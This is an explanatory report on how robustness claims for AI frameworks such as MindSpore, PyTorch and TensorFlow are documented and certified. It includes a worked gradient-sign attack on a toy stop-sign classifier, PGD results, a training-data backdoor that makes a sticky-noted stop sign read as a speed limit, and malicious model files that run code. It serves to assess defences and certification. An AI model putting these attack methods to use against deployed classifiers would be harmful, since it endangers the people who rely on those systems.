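# Security assurance of open-source AI frameworks: how robustness claims are documented, certified and checked

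## Frameworks, adversarial examples and the meaning of a security certificate

An AI framework is a software library that developers use to define, train and run deep-learning models. PyTorch, TensorFlow and Huawei's MindSpore are open-source examples. Some framework providers also publish tools that they say help make models robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong but a person would not. Huawei also had MindSpore 1.2 (in 2022) and MindSpore 1.9 (in 2024) evaluated under the Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of IT products.

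Suppose an application developer has used MindSpore 1.9 to build a traffic sign classifier. The framework has a certificate at evaluation assurance level 4 (EAL4), a grade for the depth of the evaluation, not the strength of the product. The developer wants to know whether the certificate means the classifier will still recognise a stop sign after someone has tampered with the image.

Brown (2024) sets out the scope of the evaluation in *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9*, written for TrustCB, the Dutch body that issued the certificate. MindSpore is a library for application developers, and the evaluation covered two uses of it, both in computer vision: hardening a model against adversarial examples and attacking a model with them. Building applications that define and train a model, or that run trained models on new samples, was out of scope. The certificate therefore covers tools that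 the developer could have used to improve the classifier, but not the classifier itself, which the laboratory never saw.

### From framework to application

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, but they develop neural networks less directly. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) describe the process in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, from the standpoint of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The developer chooses an untrained network, training data, a learning algorithm and a required level of performance, then trains the network. If the result is too weak, the developer starts again from new random values or changes the conditions. Finally, the developer tests the network on data not used in training.

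The framework supplies code for the network's building blocks and for the learning algorithm. Training produces a model, which is a large set of numbers (its parameters) that the framework's provider has normally never seen. The developer then builds this model into an application, where it might, for example, receive images from a camera and send its output to a braking system.

A framework may contain bugs or backdoors, and so may a pre-trained network that a developer builds on. Training data can also be bad. Berghoff and colleagues describe an attacker who adds manipulated pictures to the training set so that the finished model reads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. The model still recognises ordinary stop signs, so the usual tests do not reveal the problem. Evaluating the framework would not reveal it either, because the fault is in the data.

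Robustness to adversarial examples likewise comes from the training, not the library. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used the same training method for two image-recognition models. Under their strongest attack, the model for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) classified 89% of test images correctly, while the model for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) classified 46% correctly. They allowed the attacker much bigger changes to the digits than to the photographs, so the gap in robustness is larger than these figures suggest.

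### Budgets, attackers and the gradient sign

Attacks that feed adversarial examples to a finished model are called evasion attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies them by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. This is often enough, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and use the altered images against the real target. Researchers run white-box tests, which assume an unusually well-informed attacker, because they come closest to the worst case.

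A test also has to set the largest change the attacker may make, called the perturbation budget and written ε. For images, the budget usually applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker may change every pixel at once, each by up to ε in either direction. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a well-known network's classification of a photograph with an ε of 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after conversion to the network's own scale.

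An attack budget, ε, is hard to interpret without the pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an attacker with an ε of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell them apart. Mądry and colleagues used this argument to question an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at an ε of 0.7. MindSpore's *Adversarial Attacks with Fast Gradient Sign Method*, a tutorial for application developers, demonstrates an attack with an ε of 0.5 on a digit classifier but does not state the pixel scale. Readers have to look up how the data loader prepares the images before they can compare this ε with those reported elsewhere.

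The attack in that tutorial is the one that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. During training, an algorithm computes how the loss (a number that is high when the model's answer is bad) depends on the parameters, and shifts the parameters so as to lower it. The attacker leaves the parameters alone, computes how the loss depends on each pixel, and shifts the pixels so as to raise it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

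Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the parameters and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel with a non-zero slope moves by exactly ε.

A toy classifier multiplies an image's four pixels by the weights w = (2, −3, 4, −1), adds the products to get a score z, and converts the score into a probability of "stop sign" with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An image of a stop sign has the pixels x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.7). Its score is 1.2 − 1.2 + 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62, so the classifier labels it correctly. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is about (−0.76, 1.13, −1.51, 0.38), with the signs (−, +, −, +). Changing each pixel by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its sign gives the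 altered image x′ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.8). The new score is 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.5, which lowers the probability to 0.38, and the classifier no longer labels the image a stop sign.

The score fell by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 10 = 1. Goodfellow and colleagues generalize this to n inputs with weights of average size m, where the step moves the score by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of inputs. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and at the toy example's average weight of 2.5, changing each by 0.001 would move the score by almost 2. When they tried the method on a real classifier of the same simple kind, which distinguished 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at an ε of 0.25.

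In the toy the slope is the same everywhere in direction, so a single step does all the damage that the budget allows. Deep networks bend. Projected gradient descent (PGD) copes with this by taking many smaller steps and recomputing the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back within that limit. Mądry and colleagues attacked the digit model with up to 100 steps of 0.01 and ε = 0.3, and repeated the attack from 20 random starting points.

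How much the choice of attack matters is plain from their results for a single CIFAR-10 model, all at ε = 8 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255:

| Attack | What the attacker works from | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One gradient-sign step | The model itself (white-box) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The model itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The model itself (white-box) | 45.8% |
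| PGD, 7 steps | An independently trained copy (black-box) | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on unaltered images (black-box) | 86.0% |

These results are from 2017, and the gap between them matters more here than their absolute values. A provider could truthfully advertise this model's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under attack, as 86% or 46%. The figure is usable only when it is reported with the attack and its budget.

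Even then, the certificate does not cover attackers who ignore the perturbation budget. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which Apruzzese and others examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by using gradients. Researchers have also fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers, which change a few pixels a great deal and leave most unchanged.

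### Adversarial training

The main defence turns the attack into training material. Mądry and colleagues define the aim as finding the parameters with the lowest worst-case loss:

minimise over θ: E[ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes δ that the budget allows, and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization, while the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, the training program takes a batch of images, runs PGD on them against the current model, and then makes an ordinary training step on the altered images with their correct labels. It repeats this for every batch, which takes a lot of computation.

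Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a version that needed less computation, with single gradient-sign steps and equal weight on altered and unaltered images. The error of their digit model on gradient-sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but this tested only the kind of attack they had trained on. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on single-step examples with a large budget learned to handle only those examples and showed no robustness to PGD.

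Model size also mattered. Small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave the same answer for every image, although the same networks could learn the task from unaltered images. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, from 95.2% to 87.3% for their large CIFAR-10 network.

A framework provider can ship a correct PGD routine and a correct training loop, but it cannot promise that the finished model will be robust. The application developer chooses the data, the network, the budget and the number of attack steps, and any of these can determine whether the model is robust.

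The program also falls short of the formula. If training found the worst permitted change to every image and kept the loss low there, no permitted change could fool the model on those images, but PGD finds only a bad change, which may not be the worst. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around a handful of images, found that the losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They granted that isolated worse points might exist. The field's record justified their caution. Vassilev and colleagues recount how one team circumvented 13 published defences and another bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. They count adversarial training among the few approaches that have held up, but still call resisting evasion without losing accuracy an open problem. NIST concedes on its *AI Research* page,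 updated in August 2026, that existing guidance cannot comprehensively deal with evasion attacks.

### What "certified" can mean

Someone who reads that a tool or a model is "certified" for robustness may be looking at quite different kinds of claim.

The weakest form of assurance is a provider's own declaration. For example, MindSpore's tutorial says that its companion library, MindSpore Armour (also called MindArmour), offers modules "to enhance model security". That may well be true, and anyone can test it because the code is open, but only the provider vouches for it.

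A Common Criteria certificate is a third party's finding that a product meets stated requirements. Brown writes that when TrustCB awards one, it asserts that the product complies with the requirements in a document called the security target. The product's developer writes those requirements, and the finding covers only them. Below, "certified" has only this meaning.

Researchers also use the word for a mathematical proof that no change within a given budget alters a model's answer. Such a proof is possible for the toy classifier. Its score for the unaltered image is 0.5, and changes of up to 0.04 per pixel can lower the score by at most 0.04 × 10 = 0.4, so no attack within that budget can flip the answer. The proof covers only one model, one image and one budget. Deep networks need much more demanding methods, such as randomised smoothing or formal verification, and with smoothing the proof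 typically succeeds for only some of the test images. The rest of this report uses "proven robustness" for this meaning, to distinguish it from certification.

A Common Criteria certificate does not require a proof of this sort, and a researcher can prove properties of a model built with an uncertified framework. The traffic-sign developer has a certificate for the library, but has neither a certificate nor a proof for the classifier unless somebody produces one.

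### Who does what in a Common Criteria evaluation

According to Common Criteria (2022), the general part of the standard, evaluations exist because many owners of valuable assets lack the expertise to judge security measures and do not always want to rely solely on the sellers' word.

In the standard, "developer" means the organisation responsible for the product under evaluation. For MindSpore, the developer is Huawei, not a person who trains a traffic-sign classifier with it. Huawei was also the sponsor, the party that requests and supports the evaluation. A developer supplies the security target, the user guidance, the design evidence and its own tests.

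The laboratory examines this evidence, runs tests and looks for weaknesses. SGS Brightsight, a commercial laboratory in Delft, evaluated version 1.9. It needs a licence from TrustCB for such work, and the licence depends on accreditation under ISO 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. Its evaluators give a verdict on each assurance requirement, meaning each piece of evidence or testing that the evaluation must include.

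TrustCB, the certification body, oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate. It is a private company that runs the Dutch scheme in cooperation with the Ministry of the Interior. The Common Criteria portal lists eighteen countries whose schemes issue certificates and eighteen more that accept them. Under the rules in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, member countries treat a certificate at EAL3 or above as equivalent to EAL2 unless it follows a collaborative protection profile, which is a set of requirements that an international technical community has agreed on for a type of product.

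The security target is the document to read first. It defines the target of evaluation, which is the exact product, version and functions that the laboratory examines. This may be only part of what the provider sells, and the standard forbids presenting the evaluation of a part as the evaluation of the whole. The document also lists the threats, the assumptions about the product's surroundings, and the functional requirements that the security functions must meet. The laboratory checks the product but not whether a customer's surroundings match the assumptions, so a developer who works under other conditions gets less from the certificate than its wording suggests. Common Criteria also warns that evaluators who apply unsuitable methods or look at irrelevant properties can produce meaningless results.

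Two further documents record the outcome. The certification report is the certification body's public summary, which is twelve pages long for MindSpore 1.9. The evaluation technical report is the laboratory's full account, with procedures, expected results and observed results. It is confidential because it contains proprietary information. Outsiders can therefore read Huawei's claims and learn that the laboratory was satisfied, but they cannot see the measurements behind that judgment.

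Brown restricts the results to the evaluated version, which consists of MindSpore 1.9.0, MindArmour 1.9.1 and MindInsight 1.9.0. The laboratory used a 2017 revision of the Common Criteria, which is now in its fifth edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). Certificates stay on the official list for five years, in this case until April 2029. Attacks may improve considerably in that time, and Brown leaves customers to decide when they need a re-assessment and to request it from Huawei.

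## What framework providers publish about security and robustness

Application developers usually look first at a framework's security policy to find out what its provider promises. Many projects keep this policy with the code, in SECURITY.md. It explains how to report a security flaw and often what the maintainers count as one. Among the policies of PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, PaddlePaddle and MindSpore, only PaddlePaddle's discusses the risk that interference will cause a model to make wrong decisions. None of the five includes a figure for robustness.

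The policies differ a good deal in length. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6, and the policy of TensorFlow, Google's framework, give detailed advice on using the software safely. PaddlePaddle, from the Chinese company Baidu, combines a policy on code with one on models. MindSpore's policy is a short list of risks and advice, and a separate page describes how its security team handles reports. Keras, a library for building neural networks that runs on top of other frameworks, has only the few lines of Nacht's *Security Policy* (2023). JAX, Google's library for numerical computing and machine learning, may have no policy. Snyk, which scans open-source packages automatically, found none for version 0.8.2, released in December 2025, though such a scan could miss a policy kept elsewhere.

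| Framework | What the maintainers count as a vulnerability | Advice on untrusted models | Adversarial examples, and who must deal with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Flaws other than the risks of use that the policy lists | Use a sandbox and a restricted file format | No mention; the application developer must prepare for "bad inputs" |
| TensorFlow | Flaws in uses that the policy describes as safe | Use a sandbox | No mention; nobody named |
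| Keras | No definition | None | No mention; nobody named |
| PaddlePaddle | Memory corruption, unclean exits, and effects that an operation was not meant to have | Audit the model and use a sandbox | Mentioned; model developers and users, with Baidu's tools |
| MindSpore | Defects that affect confidentiality, integrity or availability | Check the source and use a sandbox | No mention; nobody named |

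### Models as programs

The maintainers of PyTorch and TensorFlow both treat models as programs. TensorFlow stores a model as a graph of operations powerful enough that anyone who loads an untrusted graph should assume it can run any code on the machine. Even a checkpoint, which holds saved values such as parameters, can do harm. If an application builds a file path from text in the checkpoint, whoever supplied the checkpoint can choose which file the application reads or overwrites.

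PyTorch has a similar problem with its files because, according to its *Serialization semantics*, it saves and loads them by default with Python's pickle, a format that can carry instructions along with data. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, described a code injection flaw in Keras 2 as an example of the same weakness. TensorFlow's maintainers know of no good way to detect a malicious model, so they recommend a sandbox, an environment that isolates the model's code from the rest of the system.

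Under PyTorch's security policy, none of the risks listed under secure use counts as a vulnerability. These risks include loading an untrusted checkpoint with the `weights_only` setting turned off. They also include using PyTorch's features for spreading work over several computers, which accept connections from anywhere and run whatever they receive. Anyone who can reach such a program over the network can therefore run code with its user's privileges, and the maintainers consider users responsible for keeping strangers off the network. One advisory about these features in GitLab's *PyTorch* collection is marked as withdrawn because it described "known functionality of PyTorch".

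The same policy makes the maintainers answerable for the uses they recommend. Switching on weights_only restricts what a file can load, and the maintainers called this secure "to our knowledge". In the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* entry of April 2025, a researcher cited that assurance and showed that a malicious file could run commands anyway. The change history of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* shows that the project amended its policy that October to document the setting's limits. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) records another flaw in the same setting, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The maintainers' assurance gave outsiders a definite claim to test, and they found it false at least twice.

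TensorFlow's maintainers accept a vulnerability report only if the flaw arises in a use that their security policy describes as safe. Memory corruption inside an operation counts as a vulnerability if an attacker can trigger it through a benign, production-quality model, but not if the attacker has to supply the model. The maintainers also do not count a model that exhausts a server's resources and brings down everything else on it, because operators can limit the rate of requests or restart the server.

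Providers have recently worked to eliminate the danger from model files. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) begins its advice on secure models with choosing a safe file format. PyTorch's maintainers rate safetensors, a format from the company Hugging Face, as the safest choice but also the most limited in what it supports. Hugging Face has since contributed it to the PyTorch Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). There is also outside evidence, which a policy cannot supply, about the code of ExecuTorch, the part of PyTorch that runs models on phones and other small devices. The security firm Trail of Bits audited that code in early 2026, according to Woeste's *PyTorch ExecuTorch Audit Complete!*.

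In all this work, "safe" means only that a file cannot take over the computer. A safe file can still contain a network that misclassifies a slightly altered stop sign as a speed limit sign.

### Safe inputs and wrong answers

TensorFlow's maintainers consider it safe to open untrusted files in eight formats, including PNG, BMP and GIF images and WAV sound. They advise using a sandbox for all other formats, including JPEG. They based the list on the security history of the libraries that decode each format. Their example of an attack is a malicious video that exploits a flaw in the decoder to run code. An adversarial image saved as a PNG doesn't need a decoder flaw. The policy describes opening it as safe, and it opens correctly, but the model gives it the wrong label.

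PyTorch's maintainers come closer to the subject when they advise developers to prepare a model against "bad inputs and prompt injections". Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker plants in the text given to a language model. The maintainers suggest testing how the model behaves under prompt injection, enforcing rules on characters and data types, filtering out scripts, and running a detector. These measures suit text, but the altered image in the earlier toy example would pass any such check because it consisted of legal values of the right type. The policy also refers readers to two papers on data poisoning, the manipulation of training data, but it does not mention adversarial examples. MindSpore's security design guide, written for developers of the framework's own modules, has a comparable gap. It requires servers to check untrusted data for size, type, length and special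 characters.

Near the top of their policy, PaddlePaddle's maintainers raise the problem of stopping a model "from outputting wrong decision results under the interference" in security-related and safety-critical uses. They point to PaddleSleeve, a set of tools that includes tests with adversarial examples, tests under simulated natural conditions, a method for removing noise from inputs, and adversarial training. They present these tools as help for "model developers and users" to evaluate and improve their models. The policy leaves that work to the application developer and makes no claim about how well a model will perform afterwards.

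The later part of the same policy returns to ordinary software and defines what counts as a security problem. PaddlePaddle's maintainers treat a bug as a security problem if malicious input corrupts memory or makes the program exit uncleanly, but not if the program stops with a proper error message, even though an attacker has managed to stop it. This part of the policy does not mention wrong answers from a working program. PaddlePaddle's listed advisories fit the definition, covering flaws such as command injection and crashes in arithmetic operations.

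MindSpore's security policy does not cover adversarial examples, although its maintainers publish a toolbox for such examples and have put it through a Common Criteria evaluation. The policy covers malicious code in graphs and model files, leaks of private data, and unprotected traffic between computers. The word "robustness" appears once, in advice on MindSpore Lite, the version for small devices, where it means that the program keeps running. According to that advice, a bad value in a model file can crash the application, and catching such errors in the code improves "robustness of your app".

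MindSpore's security team scores each reported flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard method that weighs how hard an attack is and how far it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. A defect that affects none of the three gets a score of zero. It is hard to tell whether an adversarial example would score above zero, because the attacker has not altered the model or stolen data, and the service is still running. One could argue that a wrong label damages the integrity of the output, but MindSpore's criteria describe integrity in terms of tampering with information, and the eight advisories on the page all concern memory overflows or divisions by zero. A notice below the advisories stated that version 1.9.0 was undergoing Common Criteria certification. That evaluation covered the tools for attacking and hardening models, though a reader could easily have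 thought it covered the kind of flaw listed in the advisories.

Keras's policy asks people to report flaws privately and to give its volunteer maintainers 90 days to work on a fix. It does not define a vulnerability or mention models or inputs. According to the GitHub Advisory Database (2025), a researcher found that Keras silently ignored its safe-loading setting for one type of file, and got no reply after reporting the flaw to the address in the policy.

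Maintainers can reasonably leave adversarial examples out of a list of vulnerabilities. They can repair a faulty decoder and send every user the same patch, but no patch to the library will make an existing traffic-sign classifier robust, because the weakness comes from the training. If every successful adversarial example counted as a flaw in the framework, maintainers would keep receiving reports of problems they could not fix. This does not explain why adversarial examples go unmentioned, however. PyTorch's maintainers already list several risks that they leave to the user, and they could add a line saying that a model's behaviour under attack is one of them.

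### What the toolboxes document

Most robustness tools are separate from the frameworks. MindSpore's documentation for version 2.0 describes its robustness package, MindArmour, which contains white-box and black-box attacks, adversarial training, detectors that try to recognise adversarial examples before the model acts on them, and a module for evaluating the results. Other parts of the package measure how much a model reveals about its training data, encrypt model files, and monitor incoming data for drift, a gradual change that can make a model unreliable even without an attacker.

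MindArmour also offers fuzz testing, a software testing technique in which a program generates many varied inputs and looks for failures. Its version for neural networks tracks neuron coverage, which is how many of the network's units an input activates and over what range of values. The tool changes its test inputs to reach units and values that earlier inputs missed, which may provoke errors that ordinary test data would not reveal. An error found this way is evidence against the model, but a run without errors is much weaker evidence for it, because the tool tries only the inputs it generates and a network can still give a wrong answer through units the test has covered.

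The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) works with PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras and several other libraries. IBM started it and in July 2020 moved it to LF AI, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. The project reports 39 attack modules. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* explains the groups they fall into by the attacker's aim: evasion changes the input, poisoning changes the training data, extraction steals a model by querying it, and inference exposes private training data. ART also has 29 defence modules. Some alter the input before the model sees it or the output afterwards, while others change the training, transform the model or detect attacks.

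ART's feature list contains three robustness metrics, one "certification" metric and one "verification" metric. Both terms refer to proven robustness, not to a third-party certificate.

Baidu researchers published a comparable toolbox, Advbox (Goodman, Hao et al., 2020), before PaddlePaddle's policy pointed users to PaddleSleeve. Advbox generates adversarial examples for six frameworks, including PaddlePaddle, PyTorch and TensorFlow, and benchmarks models' robustness. It can also attack commercial machine-learning services that expose only their outputs. Because Advbox and ART both work across frameworks, PyTorch developers can use them to test models against adversarial examples, which PyTorch's policy doesn't mention.

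A toolbox is useful for this only if its attacks work properly, because a broken attack makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a programmer had written a minus sign instead of a plus in the toy example's attack. The score for "stop sign" would have risen from 0.5 to 1.5, and the probability from 0.62 to 0.82. The model would appear to have withstood the attack and become more confident. A wrong pixel scale or too few attack steps also makes a model look better than it is, and these errors are harder to catch than a reversed sign.

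Toolbox providers could address this by publishing how well each attack works on a model whose robustness other researchers have already measured. Neither MindArmour's overview nor ART's contains such a comparison, or any figure for how robust a model becomes after training with the tools. Both overviews describe what the methods are for, but users have to measure how well they perform. Because the code is open, outsiders can inspect it, or run two libraries' versions of the same attack on one model and compare the results. Unlike ART, MindArmour has figures for selected functions in a Common Criteria security target, but its documentation overview does not repeat them.

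### Hashes, signatures and build records

A developer using a toolbox needs to know that the downloaded package is the one its provider released. The simplest check is a hash, or checksum, a short string computed from the whole file. Changing even one byte changes the hash, so if the download's hash matches the one the provider published for its file, the two files are identical. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file. Build provenance records the source code and build system that produced the package.

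PyTorch's policy explains unusually openly why such records need a trustworthy build system. The project tests proposed changes on expensive hardware. To save time, it reuses stored results and sometimes runs unrelated jobs one after another on the same machine. An attacker could leave a program on such a machine to wait for the next job, or corrupt the stored results. The maintainers therefore tell people not to use packages from routine testing. They build releases from scratch on temporary machines, allow uploads only from protected branches of the code, and keep the upload passwords out of the repository's own storage for secrets. They also avoid publishing packages on GitHub's release pages, because anyone with permission to change the repository could overwrite them there.

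The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers two broader signals. Its Scorecard runs automated checks on a project's development practices, such as whether someone reviews code changes and whether the project has a security policy. Its Best Practices Badge rests largely on the maintainers' own answers to a questionnaire. A good result on either suggests that the maintainers are more likely to notice a malicious change or respond to a report. Neither shows how well a model withstands attack, because neither involves attacking one.

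These checks help someone who relies on the MindSpore certificate, which covers only the versions the laboratory evaluated. A developer can use a hash from a trustworthy source to check whether their files match those versions.

The documents that verify a package do not show whether a classifier trained with it is robust to attack. A developer could use the same package, with the same hash, to train a network twice, once on ordinary images and once on adversarial images generated by projected gradient descent (PGD). The two models would behave very differently under attack, yet the same package documents would be valid for both. Signing the finished model does not show that it is robust either. If an attacker had manipulated the training data, an honest developer could unknowingly sign the compromised model, and the signature would still be valid.

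### Declarations by the supplier

In *FactSheets*, IBM researchers (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed that suppliers publish the missing information about performance themselves. They modelled the idea on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document common in industries such as telecommunications, in which a company gives written assurance that its product meets stated requirements. The company does its own testing, and the declaration is often voluntary. A FactSheet would state an AI service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. The security part would cover robustness to adversarial attacks. The document would also list the scenarios in which the supplier had tested the service and the tasks it should not be used for.

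At about the same time, Mitchell and others proposed a similar idea, model cards, which describe a single trained model, its intended context of use, and its performance under various conditions. Gebru and others proposed datasheets for datasets. Arnold and colleagues designed FactSheets to describe the finished service because that is what a customer's programmers use, often without the expertise of the people who built it. They added that combining safe components can produce an unsafe system, and that a safe system can sometimes contain unsafe components. The same reasoning applies to frameworks, which are further removed from the finished product than models are. A framework provider could honestly complete a FactSheet about its library and still have nothing to enter about the robustness of a customer's classifier.

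Arnold and colleagues recognized the main weakness of self-declaration, which is that a supplier who chooses the metrics and test conditions may choose those "which present the service in a favorable light". Such choices can greatly affect the results. The choice of attack alone nearly doubled the score of the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues tested. Arnold and colleagues wanted standard definitions precise enough for customers to repeat the measurements, and thought this might make compulsory third-party testing unnecessary. They also worried that forcing outside validation on a young industry before anyone knew which requirements mattered could hold it back.

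They looked at how other industries handle the choice. American manufacturers can declare that many consumer products comply with safety rules, but they must have children's products tested by an accepted laboratory. Independent agencies rate corporate bonds, whereas a company that issues shares writes its own prospectus, which a regulator examines. They argued that outside checks make most sense in mature industries that have good reason to believe that products meeting their requirements are safer. On that view, a requirement about adversarial robustness was a doubtful candidate for outside checks in 2018, because there was no agreement on which attacks a test should include.

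The proposal did not become a common format for the frameworks. None of the policies compared above follows it, and IBM later used the name for a feature of its governance software that lets a company keep records about its own models. FactSheets were meant to be voluntary at first, so a provider that publishes none breaks no commitment. Without them, developers must rely on policies and feature lists, which are reliable mainly as statements of what a provider intends to support and where it thinks its responsibility ends. TensorFlow's maintainers, for instance, have committed to taking responsibility for a dangerous flaw in their PNG decoder. PaddlePaddle's maintainers have shown that they consider adversarial examples worth testing for, but a buyer cannot infer from this how a model will score.

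A performance claim needs to specify at least a model, a dataset, an attack, a budget and a result, so that others can try to reproduce the result. Among the providers' documents, the security target for MindSpore comes closest to this because it gives figures for named functions. It too begins as a supplier's declaration. Huawei (2022) says in the opening notice that it provides the document's statements "AS IS", without warranties, unless a customer's contract provides otherwise.

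## The MindSpore security target: what was claimed

The laboratory evaluated MindSpore 1.9 against Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024), a public document of about forty pages. The first half defines what the laboratory should examine, which threat the product counters and what the evaluators may assume. The second half sets the requirements, with figures for eleven attacks and two defences on two image classifiers.

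### Scope

The evaluation covers hardening and attacking computer-vision models. It excludes speech and text models, as well as the ordinary training and running of models, which Huawei calls "unsecured" uses. It focuses on "generalized attack and hardening of generated models, not the individual models themselves".

The document describes more functions than the evaluation covers. Several pages explain fuzz testing, differential privacy (which adds noise during training to limit what a model can reveal about any one person), and a tool for estimating how much a model leaks about its training data. None of these has a functional requirement, so the certificate contains no finding about them. MindInsight, which draws charts of the training process, is named as part of the certified version, but Huawei lists it among the supporting tools that are out of scope. The metrics for judging the robustness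 and privacy of other people's models, which some buyers might have cared about most, are also out of scope.

MindSpore depends on software that the laboratory did not evaluate, including more than a dozen Python libraries, the operating system and, on NVIDIA hardware, the CUDA drivers. One of the libraries, Pillow, opens image files. The certificate would therefore not be contradicted by a flaw in Pillow's image decoding, which is the kind of flaw that TensorFlow's maintainers plan for.

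Huawei identifies the evaluated packages with SHA-256 hashes for eight files, six of which are Linux builds of MindSpore for different processors. Huawei also lists Windows 10 as a suitable system, but the security target gives no hash for a Windows build of the main package.

### One threat, one policy, three assumptions

The only threat in the document is an evasion attack, in which an attacker alters an image before it reaches a protected computer-vision model, so that the model misclassifies it but a person would see no difference. This definition excludes poisoned training data, stolen models and leaks of private data, although MindArmour has tools for some of them. On a strict reading, it also excludes road signs altered with black and white stickers, because a driver can see the stickers.

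Huawei states that some attackers need to know the model and its parameters, but does not specify how much they may change an image or how much effort they can spend. Common Criteria (2017), the general part of the edition that the laboratory used, allows but does not require attackers to be described by expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. It also calls the definition of the security problem "axiomatic", meaning that the standard does not cover how a developer arrives at the list of threats, but it states that the usefulness of the results depends strongly on that list.

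The security target lists the ability to generate attacks as an organisational security policy. In the Common Criteria standard, this term means a rule that a real or hypothetical organisation imposes where the product is used, such as a government's standard for passwords. Huawei does not name an organisation. It probably chose this odd label because every objective for a product must trace back to a threat or a policy, and making adversarial examples does not by itself counter a threat. The policy covers only attacks on the "original unprotected" model. An application developer may ignore the threat or the policy if it does not matter for the application, and the functions remain available either way.

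Huawei then makes three assumptions:

- The computers on which MindSpore runs have a secure configuration, so that no attacker can get at the data stored on them or passing between them.
- The application uses the MindArmour functions that suit its purpose, learns from a trustworthy training set, and checks the format of incoming data before the model processes it.
- The application developer does not use the retraining function while the model is in service.

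The second assumption matters most. It excludes the attack using the stop sign with the yellow sticky note, because that attack relies on manipulated training data. It also leaves the developer to decide which functions suit the application. The format check does little against the one threat Huawei names, because adversarial images can pass it. Huawei gives no reason for the third assumption, but an obvious one is that if a model keeps learning from the images it receives, anyone who can send it images can influence its training.

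Evaluators accept such assumptions as true, and the assumptions are, in the words of the Common Criteria standard, "not tested in any way". The standard allows assumptions only about a product's surroundings, not about its own behaviour. This division suits a firewall or a smart card, but an AI framework's surroundings include the application developer's choice of data, functions and settings, which largely determine whether the finished model is robust. The laboratory evaluated the framework's part, and the standard allowed Huawei to assume that the developer would do the rest well.

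### The objectives and the choice of EAL4

Huawei derives two objectives from the threat and the policy. MindSpore must provide a model with "high image classification accuracy under the adversarial sample attacks" and let the developer retrain a model on different types of adversarial example. It must also generate adversarial examples that an unprotected image classifier gets wrong.

The first objective is hard to reconcile with the scope because it calls for a good model, but the evaluation does not cover individual models. "High" is also undefined. Under the accompanying handbook for evaluators (also Common Criteria, 2017), evaluators must determine that if a product meets every functional requirement belonging to an objective, it achieves the objective. The meaning of "high" therefore depends on those requirements. For a hardened network on small colour photographs, any accuracy above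 the pass mark of 34.84% can count as "high".

The objective can arguably be read less literally, because under the Common Criteria rules, countering a threat can mean either removing it or diminishing it sufficiently. In Huawei's figures, the same network gave no correct answers before hardening, so 34.84% correct would still be a large reduction in the threat. Whether that reduction is sufficient depends on the application, since it could be enough for sorting holiday pictures in a photo library but not for controlling a braking system.

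Huawei justifies its choice of EAL4, with an added requirement for handling reports of flaws, in a single sentence, which says that the package is internally consistent and gives "an appropriate level of assurance for a deep learning framework" used by "a security-aware application developer". Huawei's *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target* (2022) used the same sentence to justify EAL2, so the sentence does not explain why Huawei chose EAL4 over EAL2.

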